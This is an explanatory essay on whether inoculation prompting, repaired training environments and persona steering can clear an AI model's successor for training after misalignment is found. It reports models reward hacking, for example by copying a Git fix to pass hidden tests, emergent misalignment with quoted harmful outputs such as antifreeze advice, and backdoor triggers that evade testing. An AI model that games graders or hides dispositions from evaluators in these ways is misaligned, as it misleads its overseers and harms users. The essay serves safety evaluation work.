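# Whether inoculation prompting, repaired training environments and persona steering can clear an AI model's successor for training

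## Why a finding in one model can block the next, and what the three remedies claim

A large language model is a neural network that learns from text and produces text. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train these networks to work as assistants and, increasingly, as agents that write and run software on their own. Each new model is usually trained in much the same way as the last, with similar data, practice tasks and scoring. Alignment is the effort to make a model's behaviour match what its developers and users intend. A misaligned model may cheat on its tasks, deceive its users or give them harmful advice.

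Testers sometimes find serious misalignment in a model that has already finished training. If the developer is about to train the next model the same way, the finding is a problem for that model too. Three remedies might solve it. In inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that it is allowed to behave badly. Environment patching fixes the training tasks that rewarded cheating, and persona steering acts on internal signals linked to a malicious character. Whoever has to approve the next training run needs to know what a remedy changes in the model before being reassured by it, and that requires a rough understanding of how training works.

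### How developers train a model

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The network predicts the next word in an enormous body of text, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the actual next word slightly more probable. A pretrained network can continue almost any kind of text, pleasant or vicious, because it has learned from both.

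Supervised fine-tuning then narrows this down. The developer assembles a much smaller set of prompts, each paired with a response, and trains the network to reproduce the responses. Most of what makes a chatbot polite and helpful can come from this stage.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task without being given a response to imitate. A grader (a program, or sometimes another model) gives the attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Researchers call the task, together with its files, tools and grader, an environment.

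It also matters whether the model wrote the text it is trained on. Training is on-policy when the model produced the outputs itself, as is normal in reinforcement learning, and off-policy when they came from elsewhere, such as human writers or a different model. Fine-tuning is often off-policy, though a developer can make it on-policy by sampling responses from the model and training on those. Much of the published research on misalignment uses off-policy fine-tuning, while the large runs that companies now hesitate over use reinforcement learning. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, think Anthropic's production reinforcement learning runs are probably on-policy, so results from off-policy fine-tuning may not carry over to them.

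### Reward hacking

A reward captures only part of what the developer wants. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), for example, describes environments that developers build from real software projects. The agent receives a past version of the project and a description of a bug. The grader then runs hidden tests that fail on that version and pass once the bug is fixed. Passing the tests is a proxy for a correct fix, but an agent can also pass them without working out the fix itself.

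*Maco-RL* (2026) describes a case from a task on Django, a toolkit for building websites. The model's copy of the project still included later changes in Git, the software that logs every change to the code. The model used a Git command to look up the fix that Django's programmers had written, edited the function and checked the result. This happened in a test, but the same kind of copying also occurred in the model's training runs, where it earned reward.

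This is reward hacking, which means earning a high training reward by exploiting a flaw in the task or its grader instead of doing the task. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scored well, so it reinforces a successful cheat as much as a real solution. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) makes the same point about careless tests, which train the wrong behaviour when they accept a wrong fix.

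Models can do this even when they understand the instructions. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, reports that models exploited bugs in scoring code, yet when asked, they disavowed such strategies and showed that they knew users did not want them. Other evidence, however, suggests that models often frame an exploit as legitimate problem-solving. That is how a researcher named Thaman interpreted a count, cited in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's written reasoning. A model that cheats while reasoning that cheating is allowed is perhaps less alarming than one that cheats against a rule it can state. This difference is also relevant to inoculation prompting, which works by changing what the model has been told is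 allowed.

### Emergent misalignment

Reward hacking may be hard to contain, because a model that learns to cheat at programming may learn more than that. An experiment that Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and his colleagues first reported in February 2025 suggested as much. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they collected 6,000 examples in which a user asks for simple code, such as a function that copies a file, and the assistant supplies code with a security hole. Nothing in the examples labelled the code as insecure. The team fine-tuned several models on them, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, and then asked the models questions unrelated to programming.

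As expected, the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code. It also declared that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazis, and suggested that a user who was fed up with their husband give him muffins containing antifreeze. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were clearly misaligned, and on a larger set 5.9% were. GPT-4o without this fine-tuning almost never gave such answers. The team used the term emergent misalignment for broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind. Most of the model's answers were still normal, so a test with only a few questions could miss the effect.

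The controls are as informative as the main result. Evans (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk by one of the experiment's authors, went through them:

- When the team replaced the insecure code with secure code, the misalignment did not appear.
- When the users in the prompts asked for insecure code and gave a reason, for instance that they needed it for teaching, there was again essentially no misalignment on the same questions.
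- A model that the team had fine-tuned to accept harmful requests behaved quite differently from the insecure-code model, which still refused most such requests.

The teaching control suggests that insecure code alone is not enough to produce the effect, which seems to depend on what the code implies about the assistant that wrote it. Evans suggested that an honest assistant would rarely give a novice dangerous code without a warning, while a malicious one might do so often. Training that makes such code more probable therefore also pushes the model slightly towards being malicious at each step. The model could fit the training data by being malicious only when it writes code, but every example shows bad behaviour, so none discourages it from becoming malicious more generally. Evans presented this as an early step, and his team did not claim to have a full explanation.

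Other groups have reproduced the effect with other material. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers at Imperial College London used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, and their models gave malicious answers 40% of the time. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) lists reward hacks among the kinds of data that produce emergent misalignment, so a training run that rewards cheating may teach much more than cheating. The size of this effect in a real run is less certain. The same paper cites an argument by Minder and colleagues that training on narrow data alone is an unrealistic stand-in for full training, in which bad examples are a small part of a large mixture.

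### Evidence about a model that does not exist yet

Suppose a developer has trained and examined one model, the predecessor, and wants approval to train another, the successor. Nobody can test the successor before it is trained, so a reviewer has to judge it from the planned data and environments, smaller trial runs, and the predecessor.

Developers can forecast only some of a model's properties from plans and trial runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, reports that they can predict a model's average prediction error before training, but that individual capabilities sometimes appear too abruptly to be extrapolated. One method uses only small models to predict whether a capability will have emerged in models with up to four times their computing budget. Another uses measurements of the training process to predict later reward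 hacking, with a ROC-AUC of 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but these measurements can only be taken once a run has started. According to the survey, runs also differ from one another, so a forecast from a single run is uncertain.

Forecasts from training data can likewise get the direction of a change right but its size wrong. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen3-14B, an openly available model, on harmless instructions with no safety content raised its rate of unsafe behaviour from 40.75% to 44.85%. The forecast made before the fine-tuning was 52.10%, which predicted a rise nearly three times as large as the actual one.

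A developer can also delay a training run to gather more evidence. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) quotes the company's plan to run smaller-scale training and evaluations in the meantime, to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding."

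Still, the predecessor is usually the best available evidence about its successor, because it is a full-sized product of nearly the same process and people have tested and used it. A reviewer who would have taken clean results from the predecessor as grounds for approval therefore cannot dismiss bad results as being about a different model. Reviewers also cannot safely assume that a more capable successor will outgrow the problem. In the insecure-code experiments, the small GPT-4o mini showed no misalignment unless the question asked for code, GPT-4o showed a fair amount, and Evans reported substantially higher rates for the newer GPT-4.1. Misalignment rose with capability in these results, though a handful of models on one evaluation do not establish a general rule.

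Here, a "disqualifying finding" means evidence of misalignment in an existing model that is serious enough to count against training its successor the same way. The term has no legal force. A developer can respond to such a finding by changing the training method, since the finding counts against reusing the old one.

### Safety cases

Other industries have a standard form for such replies, called a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system poses no unacceptable risk when people use it in a stated setting. It sets out the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which all this holds. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. The developer must explain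 why the test results mean that the risk is acceptable, as well as show that it ran the recommended tests.

Safety cases spread after accidents in the 1960s to 1980s, when critics in sectors such as energy and transport came to doubt that following design rules made a plant or a railway safe. Some critics of safety cases say they can give false assurance because good ones are very hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work, though practitioners mostly think well of them. Safety cases are usually about deployment, and Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define them as arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy. Buhl and colleagues note that a developer could also use one to decide whether to start a training run.

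OpenAI took up that use on 28 September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, writing that "structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run." It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced and said it had held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to have more time to meet its safety standards.

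A disqualifying finding makes a hole in such an argument. The three remedies are candidates for filling it.

### What the remedies claim

In **inoculation prompting**, developers add an instruction that requests or permits the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then use the trained model without it. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, claim that a model trained this way learns what is useful in the data but later shows much less of the unwanted trait. They suggest that the instruction makes the bad behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general.

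**Environment patching** repairs tasks and graders so that they no longer reward cheating. The claim is that a model never rewarded for cheating will not learn to cheat, or develop any broader misalignment that comes with it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports a version of this claim from OpenAI's September guidelines, that avoiding positive reinforcement of reward hacks reduces misaligned behaviour.

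**Persona steering** changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. It rests on the claim that some directions in the activations track character traits such as malice, and that shifting the activations along such a persona direction changes how strongly the model shows the trait. In a variant called preventative steering, developers add the malice direction during training and stop adding it afterwards. The theory is that, with the direction already supplied, training doesn't need to change the weights to produce the trait.

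All three remedies are meant to produce a model that behaves better after training. But a model can do better on tests for two reasons, and a reviewer needs to know which one applies. The remedy may have removed the disposition, meaning the model's tendency to behave badly across contexts, including untested ones. Or it may have left the disposition in place and hidden it from ordinary tests. Dubiński and colleagues have found models that look aligned until a prompt resembles their training data. If the disposition is gone, the developer has a real answer to the disqualifying finding. If it is only hidden, the clean results would still go into the safety case as evidence, and the successor could come out of training with the same fault.

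## What it means for a disposition to be removed rather than hidden

A model can behave well in one situation and misbehave in another, so its disposition has to be defined across situations. Let a context, c, be everything the model receives before it answers: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's message, and any files or earlier conversation. Models generate text partly at random, so the same context can produce a good answer one time and a bad one the next. Let m(c) be the probability that the answer in context c is misaligned. The model's disposition is the whole function m, including its values in contexts nobody has tried, while a test measures m in only a few contexts.

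In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same quantity, which they call a query's elicitation probability. The direct way to estimate it is to sample many answers to one query and calculate the share that show the behaviour. They found that many queries have a small but non-zero elicitation probability, even queries that the model nearly always refuses.

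It is therefore fairer to judge a repaired model against a baseline, the rate of bad behaviour in a comparable model that never had the bad training, than to expect a rate of zero. Dubiński and colleagues used two such models when they tested inoculation prompting on insecure code: GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning and GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on secure code. The comparison matters most when the prompt invites bad behaviour. If a tester tells a model "You are a malicious, evil assistant", a nasty answer may only show that the model follows instructions.

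The rate also depends on what the grader counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, and the broadest also counts failures to refuse and gibberish. A developer who switched definitions between the predecessor and the repaired model could report a lower m(c) for the repaired model even if both behaved the same way.

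### Five outcomes

Suppose training by the old method gives a model an m(c) well above the baseline, and the developer tries a remedy. There are five possible outcomes.

- The model never acquired the disposition: m(c) stayed at the baseline in every context throughout training.
- The remedy removed it: m(c) had risen, and it came back down to the baseline in every context.
- The remedy lowered it everywhere: m(c) is smaller than in the untreated model but still above the baseline.
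- The remedy confined it: m(c) is at the baseline in most contexts and above it in some, such as those that contain a trigger.
- Something outside the weights blocks it, for example a protective system prompt or a steering signal that the developer adds while the model runs. When the developer takes this away, m(c) goes back up.

With invented rates and a baseline of zero, the outcomes might look like this:

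| Outcome | Ordinary question | Coding question | Question with a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 20% | 25% | 40% |
| Never acquired | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Removed | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Lowered everywhere | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Confined | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| Blocked, intervention running | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Blocked, intervention stopped | 20% | 25% | 40% |

A tester who asks only ordinary and coding questions can't tell the confined model from the one that never acquired the disposition. Tests of the finished model also can't show whether training removed the disposition or the model never acquired it. To find out, the developer needs to test checkpoints, the copies of the weights it saved during training.

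A remedy can partly lower a disposition and partly confine it to triggers. Dubiński and colleagues found that the remedies they tried often brought the ordinary rate of unwanted behaviour to about zero and also reduced the rate under triggers. In one of their experiments, however, using the inoculation prompt as a trigger brought out the behaviour more often than it had appeared in models without the remedy.

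### Masked and finkish dispositions

Philosophers have argued about a similar problem with glass. A glass packed in foam would not break when struck, but most people would still call it fragile. This counts against the natural definition of a fragile glass as one that would break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) credits the example to Mark Johnston, who called the packing a masker, and to Alexander Bird, who called it an antidote.

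C. B. Martin found a different kind of counterexample. He imagined a live electrical wire attached to a device that makes the wire go dead the moment a conductor touches it. David Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, calls a disposition finkish if it would vanish straight away when put to the test. He adds the example of a fragile glass, identical to the others from its production line, whose owner is a sorcerer. If anyone strikes it, the sorcerer will instantly cast a spell that makes it tough. Lewis argues that the glass is fragile for now, because it is exactly like the other glasses, which are fragile.

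On his own definition, a fragile glass has some internal property, its causal basis, that would combine with a blow to make it break. *Antidotes all the way down?* (Bird, 2004) uses the causal basis to distinguish finks from antidotes. A fink removes the causal basis, while an antidote leaves it in place and interferes with the other conditions that breaking requires. Annealing, the heat treatment glass-blowers use to make a new joint less fragile, changes the glass itself, and no one has to keep doing it afterwards.

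In a language model, the causal basis of a disposition is presumably in the weights. A system prompt or a steering signal that runs only during use leaves the weights unchanged, so it hides the disposition, as packing foam protects a glass that is still fragile. Training changes the weights, so it could remove the disposition, as annealing can remove a glass's fragility. But training could also leave the original basis in place and add something that counteracts it. Bird illustrates this ambiguity with a bad-tempered man, who stops being irascible for the moment if he takes a drug that makes him placid as soon as he is provoked, but remains irascible throughout if he bites his tongue.

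A trained-in counterweight to a disposition may not count as hiding it. In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, Handfield and Bird discuss the claim that some people have a disposition to follow a rule but that their other dispositions mask it. They reject this description because some of the interfering dispositions are fairly permanent and belong to the person. On that view, a model whose weights suppress its malice in every context is less malicious, rather than a model with masked malice. The encyclopedia lists several philosophers who disagree and think that an object's own properties can be finks or maskers.

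A reviewer can leave that dispute open and ask where and when misalignment could still appear. If it appears in some contexts, the remedy confined it to those contexts. If it appears when an intervention stops, the intervention was blocking it. If it appears in no context, the present model is fine, and the remaining question is whether more training could undo whatever counteracts the misalignment.

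### What 800 clean answers show

Suppose a model's misalignment is confined to inputs that carry a trigger. In real use, 0.1% of its inputs carry the trigger, and it gives misaligned answers to 22% of those. The 0.1% is invented, but the 22% is close to a rate that Dubiński and colleagues measured under one of their cues. The model's overall rate of misaligned answers is 0.001 × 0.22 = 0.00022, or 0.022%.

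The developer draws 800 inputs at random from real use and grades one answer to each. The probability that all 800 answers are fine is (1 − 0.00022)^800, or about 84%. In just over half of the tests where all the answers are fine, none of the inputs would contain the trigger.

The expected number of failures in use is the number of queries times the failure rate, so a million queries would yield about 220 misaligned answers. Jones and colleagues put the traffic of deployed models at billions of queries a day, and one billion would yield about 220,000. If the developer instead writes its own test questions and none contains the trigger, the model always passes, whether the test has 800 questions or eight million.

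After zero failures in n trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/n, as long as n is larger than about 30. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)^n, and setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the bound. Medical researchers use this rule for side effects that did not occur in a drug trial, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that zero events do not show that the drug is harmless.

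For 800 clean answers, the upper bound is 0.375%, or 3,750 misaligned answers per million. The hypothetical model's true rate is about seventeen times lower, so the bound is correct. A reviewer would be wrong only if they concluded that the model never gives misaligned answers. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the developer would need about 13,600 random inputs. If the developer knew the trigger, it would need only 13 inputs containing it.

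*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also tells reviewers to ask how thorough the search for side effects was. The same question applies to graders. If the grader detects only half of the misaligned answers, the bound on the true rate doubles to 0.75%.

The more serious limit is that 3/n applies only to the mix of inputs the tester sampled from. A guide to drug safety evidence, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, notes that researchers can apply the rule to subgroups, such as an age group. The n must then be the number of patients in the subgroup. Of 800 random inputs to the hypothetical model, on average fewer than one carries the trigger, so the test provides almost no evidence about how the model behaves when the trigger is present.

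Sampling many answers to the same question doesn't show how a model would answer other questions. The usual test for emergent misalignment, which Dubiński and colleagues also use, samples 100 answers to each of eight questions, so its 800 answers cover only eight contexts. If none of the answers is misaligned, the upper bound on the rate of misaligned answers is 3% for each of those questions, but there is no bound for any other question.

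More elaborate statistics ease some of these problems. A developer that keeps testing until the numbers look good can't rely on a bound that holds only for a sample size fixed in advance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound that stays valid whenever the developer stops. It limits the chance that the next output contains a kind of failure not yet seen, which is close to what a reviewer worries about. But the basic method requires test inputs drawn from the same distribution as deployment, and its extension to other distributions covers known differences between the two, so the guarantee doesn't cover a trigger that enters use after the test.

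The probability of a rare failure can also be far too small to estimate by random sampling, as Parulekar and Liu (2026) say in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Jones and colleagues estimate rarer failures from small samples by extrapolating from the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, but they too assume that test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution.

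### Three routes to a successor

The evidence a developer needs also depends on how it plans to make the successor. A remedy can treat a model that already has the disposition or prevent a model from acquiring it. Dubiński and colleagues studied both inoculation prompting, which is prevention because the developer applies it while the model trains on the bad data, and fine-tuning on harmless conversations afterwards, which is treatment.

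The cheapest route is probably to **continue from the treated model**. The successor then inherits its weights and anything the treatment left in them. On this route, lowering or confining the disposition isn't enough to claim removal, and a block helps only while the developer keeps it running. The developer has to show that m(c) is back at the baseline across contexts, including contexts that resemble the bad training data, because misalignment can survive there. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 harmless examples. GPT-4o then looked aligned on the usual questions, but some misalignment remained when the prompt asked for answers in a code format.

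The developer must also show that the next stage of training won't bring the disposition back. Lewis describes objects that lack a disposition but would gain it as soon as the stimulus arrived, such as a tough glass that would turn fragile when struck. Similarly, a treated model could have lost its disposition to cheat but quickly relearn it in the first training environment that rewards cheating.

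Alternatively, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint and retrain from there with the remedy in place. This discards whatever the model learned after the checkpoint, so there may be no disposition to remove. But someone has to show that the checkpoint predates the disposition. The date on which testers first noticed misalignment is weak evidence, since a disposition confined to certain situations could have gone unnoticed earlier. The checkpoint therefore needs the same thorough tests as a treated model. The developer then has to show that the remedy prevents the disposition from developing during retraining.

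The third option is to **train a new base model with the remedy built in**, starting from pretraining. The successor shares no weights with the predecessor, so evidence that a treatment cleaned up the predecessor's weights has little direct bearing on it. The developer needs evidence that the method prevents misalignment at the new model's scale and with its data and environments. The predecessor could still influence the result if the developer uses it to write training examples or grade attempts, so the developer would have to account for those uses too.

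Both kinds of retraining depend on the remedy working again in a new run, and it may not. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, with an inoculation prompt meant to stop the model from taking on his persona. They ran the training ten times, changing only the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training. When they tested the models without a system prompt, the inoculation prompt had suppressed the persona in nine runs and failed in one.

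Tests that find no failures have the same statistical limits for training runs as for a model's answers. Ten successful runs out of ten would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a remedy that fails in up to 26% of runs. Developers can repeat small runs but can hardly repeat a frontier run, so they have to argue that the small runs are representative of the large one.

### Does anything matter besides deployment?

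A good objection to all this is that a misaligned answer harms nobody if no user ever receives it. If the developer can show that such answers are rare enough in actual use, it seems to make no difference whether the remedy removed the disposition, confined it or blocked it. Similarly, people who ship glasses in foam are right to be satisfied when the glasses arrive whole. Some philosophers would go further and say that a packed glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen. Lewis suspected that the choice between calling a disposition masked and describing it more precisely might be a matter of book-keeping.

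The objection is largely right for a fixed product. If a model does one job and its inputs hardly change, a reviewer mostly needs to know how many failures to expect, and a reliable block may be adequate.

But inputs change. Suppose a customer builds a coding tool on the hypothetical model, and every prompt the tool sends happens to contain the trigger. Within that tool, the rate of misaligned answers rises from 220 per million to 220,000 per million, although the model is the same. This can happen by accident, since a trigger can be as ordinary as a request for a particular output format. Jones and colleagues point out that data from a beta test can reduce the mismatch between testing and deployment but can't account for changes over time. The philosophers' choice of words makes no difference here either, because Choi and Gundersen agree on what matters to anyone who plans to unpack the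 glass, which is that it is disposed to break when struck without its packing.

The other reply is that the decision is about training, which changes the weights. Reinforcement learning can reward even a rare behaviour, as long as the model sometimes attempts it. At the hypothetical model's rate, a run with a million attempts and the same mix of inputs would contain about 220 misaligned ones. That number might be negligible in a product where each attempt does little damage, but in training, a faulty grader could reward any of them and reinforce the behaviour.

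This second reply has less evidence behind it than the first. Dubiński and colleagues further trained their insecure-code models on harmless conversations, which reduced misalignment. That result doesn't show what happens when later training rewards something close to the original fault. Removing the disposition doesn't guarantee good behaviour after later training either, because the baseline rate of misaligned behaviour is rarely exactly zero and a bad enough environment could presumably teach a clean model to cheat. Still, a developer that has only confined or blocked the disposition starts the next run with more misaligned behaviour for a faulty grader to reward.

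## Inoculation prompting and how it changes what a model learns

Two groups independently developed inoculation prompting and published it in October 2025, both under the title *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan and colleagues mostly studied whether it prevents broad side effects such as emergent misalignment. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues focused more on whether the model still learns the useful part of its data.

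### The procedure

The developer adds the instruction to the training prompts but leaves the responses unchanged, fine-tunes the model in the usual way, and removes the instruction before testing.

Tan and colleagues showed this with school maths problems. They rewrote the correct answers in Spanish and in capital letters, so that a solution about a girl selling clips begins "NATALIA VENDIÓ". After fine-tuning on these answers, GPT-4.1 also responded in Spanish and in capital letters when users asked about other subjects.

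Suppose a developer wants the capitals but not the Spanish. No example in the data shows capitalised English, so the developer can't just pick out the good examples. It puts "You always speak in Spanish" in the system prompt of every training example and removes the line after training. On 100 ordinary chat questions, the model trained this way almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model wrote Spanish in normal letters.

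Inoculation did not always fully separate the two traits. In GPT-4.1, inoculating against Spanish also reduced capitalisation, and Tan and colleagues don't know why. Even a harmless change in the test prompt can change the result a lot. The small open model Qwen2.5-7B gave capitalised English answers 75% of the time when the test prompt asked it to be concise, but only 35% of the time when it didn't.

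### What it prevents

To study emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues used three training datasets. One was the insecure code from the original experiments, another contained low-stakes reward hacks, and the third expressed harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on any of the three made GPT-4.1 give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced the effect in every case. It also worked on GPT-4.1 mini and a larger Qwen model.

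They also tried inoculation prompting on a backdoor, a behaviour trained into a model to appear only when the input contains a secret trigger. Their data had 6,000 insecure programs, each with a trigger in the prompt, and 6,000 secure programs without one. An instruction describing the assistant as malicious only when the prompt contained "an unusual token" (a token is a word or a fragment of text) largely disabled the trigger. The plain "malicious, evil assistant" instruction worked much less well. The developer would need to suspect that there was a trigger, but would not need to know what it was or which examples contained it.

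Another experiment tested inoculation prompting against subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from data with no visible connection to that trait. A copy of GPT-4.1 instructed to love owls wrote lists of random numbers. A second copy, fine-tuned on about 30,000 such examples, named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from 10%. Inoculation prompts that mentioned owls prevented the increase, even one telling the model that it hated owls, but a prompt about loving birds did not. These results, which Tan and colleagues regard as preliminary, suggest that an inoculation prompt's effect sometimes depends on a particular word rather than on what the prompt means.

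Wichers and colleagues tested four combinations of a useful skill and an unwanted trait in smaller models. The last column of the table shows the correlation between how strongly a prompt brings out the trait before training and how well it inoculates.

| Training data | Useful skill | Unwanted trait | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python answers written to pass one visible test | Programming | Hard-coding the expected output | 0.57 |
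| Restaurant reviews in which ambiance goes with high scores | Judging sentiment | Relying on the mention of ambiance | 0.90 |
| Maths questions in which the user is always right | Finding common divisors | Agreeing with wrong answers | 0.57 |
| Persuasive but toxic Reddit replies | Persuasion | Harassment | 0.69 |

In all four, suitable prompts reduced the trait without much loss of skill. The programming result is perhaps the most surprising, because every training example was a hack, yet with two of the four inoculation prompts the model wrote more correct solutions than before training. It could apparently learn Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the hacks without starting to hack. Inoculation also worked better than the simpler method of training normally and adding a safety instruction only at test time.

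### What stays behind

An inoculation prompt removes at most the trait it describes. The models that Tan and colleagues inoculated against malice still wrote insecure code without the instruction. Those trained on low-stakes reward hacks still performed them, although they hard-coded far fewer answers on unfamiliar programming tasks. This may be a good result if the disqualifying finding is broad malice, but if it is cheating, the developer needs a prompt about cheating, like the ones Wichers and colleagues used.

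The broad misalignment was also easy to bring back. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues tested inoculated insecure-code models with various system prompts. The models behaved well with no system prompt or with one that asked for honesty and harmlessness. The prompt "You are evil" readily produced misaligned answers, which by itself might only show that the models follow instructions. But "You write insecure code" also produced them, to a lesser degree, and so did "You write secure code". Dubiński and colleagues likewise found that prompts with the opposite meaning can bring back a suppressed trait.

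A related test makes it unlikely that the models were just obeying the prompt. Tan and colleagues think that the teaching requests in the original insecure-code experiments acted as inoculation prompts. They took models trained on those requests and gave them the system prompt "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", which asks for nothing malicious. A small fraction of the answers were misaligned, while the model before fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers under the same prompt. The fine-tuning had therefore changed the weights in a way that ordinary questions did not reveal.

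Training a model on requests to misbehave could also teach it to comply with them. Wichers and colleagues found this in two of the six models they tested. One of the two, Qwen 2.5 7B, hacked more when a prompt asked it to and complied more often with harmful requests in general. The researchers suggest adding training examples in which the model refuses.

### Which instructions work

Given the correlations in the table, developers can easily choose a prompt by measuring how strongly each candidate elicits the trait from the model before training, then training with the strongest. However, a correlation of 0.57 leaves about two-thirds of the variation unexplained, and the method failed for Qwen 2 7B, the main model in the programming experiments. That model had no instruction tuning, and none of the prompts got it to hack before training, though several inoculated it well.

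Wichers and colleagues give a simple formula for why elicitation should matter. Let T* be the level of the trait in the training data, and suppose that training brings the model to that level whenever the training prompt is present. Let E be the level the inoculation prompt already elicits before training. Then:

change in the trait on ordinary prompts = k × (T* − E)

Here k is the share of the change that carries over from prompts with the instruction to prompts without it.

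In an invented example, the training responses cheat 90% of the time, and the untrained model cheats on 5% of ordinary prompts. If an instruction raises the untrained model's rate to 80%, training has only 10 points left to add. With k = 1, the trained model then cheats on 15% of ordinary prompts, compared with 90% after normal fine-tuning. A weaker instruction that raises the untrained model's rate to only 30% would leave 60 points to learn, for a final rate of 65%.

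The formula also predicts side effects, because a prompt may elicit a useful trait along with the unwanted one. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on responses that were playful and brief, and inoculating against brevity preserved nearly all of the playfulness. When the responses were empathetic and playful, inoculating against playfulness also stopped the model from learning empathy, because playful answers tend to be empathetic and the prompt had elicited both traits.

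How well inoculation prompting works depends on the exact wording of the prompt. In the maths experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Prompts that asked the model to praise the user reduced the praise, but the model went on agreeing with wrong answers. Tan and colleagues also found that telling the model it was "malicious" nearly eliminated emergent misalignment, while "You are evil" was noticeably less effective.

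Longer training is a bigger concern for frontier runs. In preliminary experiments with the programming and Reddit data, Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation could become less effective with more training steps. They suspect that training gradually overrides the model's original understanding of the instruction, in which case E would not stay fixed. Their programming runs lasted only roughly 50 to 200 steps, so a developer can't assume that a prompt that works in a short trial will keep working in a long one.

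### Why it might work

There are three main explanations, and they lead to different expectations about whether the disposition is really absent.

One explanation is that the prompt leaves the model less to learn. Wichers and colleagues, in a summary of their paper, say that it removes the "optimization pressure" to internalise a behaviour the model already shows when asked. An experiment by Tan and colleagues supports this. They first taught a Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation prompt against Spanish, much as a direct instruction would. A similar lesson about a character called Alice, who used capitals, worked less well. In a variant with German, "You are Alice" did not protect a model that had never had the lesson. The prompt seems to help only if the model associates it with the behaviour.

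If this explanation is complete, the model never acquires the disposition, so its rate of misbehaviour in any context, m(c), should match that of the untrained model, even when the inoculation prompt is present. The cybersecurity class result contradicts this prediction, because fine-tuning had changed how the model responded to a harmless sentence.

Another explanation, from the forum post *Maybe we should pretrain on synthetic data about good-but-reward-hacking AIs*, treats training as evidence about which persona the model has. Suppose the model starts with a 98% chance of being a good assistant, which cheats on 1% of tasks, and a 2% chance of being a malicious one, which cheats on 50%. After one cheat, the two personas are about equally likely, and after a second, the probability of the malicious one is 98%. But if the prompt requests the cheat, both personas might comply 90% of the time.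 Cheating then provides no evidence about character, and the probability of the malicious persona stays at 2%.

This could explain why a prompt about malice worked even with the harmless data on odd tastes. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model had inferred some ill intent from the data and that the prompt accounted for it. On this view, the model never becomes broadly misaligned but may well keep the narrow habit. Anything else that made cheating seem compatible with good character should also prevent broad misalignment.

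The least reassuring possibility is that the model learns the trait but ties it to the prompt. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes inoculation as conditioning the harmful behaviour on the training-time prompt. The trait would then be confined, but it should return when the model sees the inoculation prompt or something like it. Consistent with this, *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts that revive the behaviour most strongly produce internal activations closer to those of the inoculation prompt. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the researchers marked the bad training data with an invented word. System prompts containing the word later raised misalignment, often even when they negated the inoculation instruction, which is hard to explain by the prompt's meaning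 alone.

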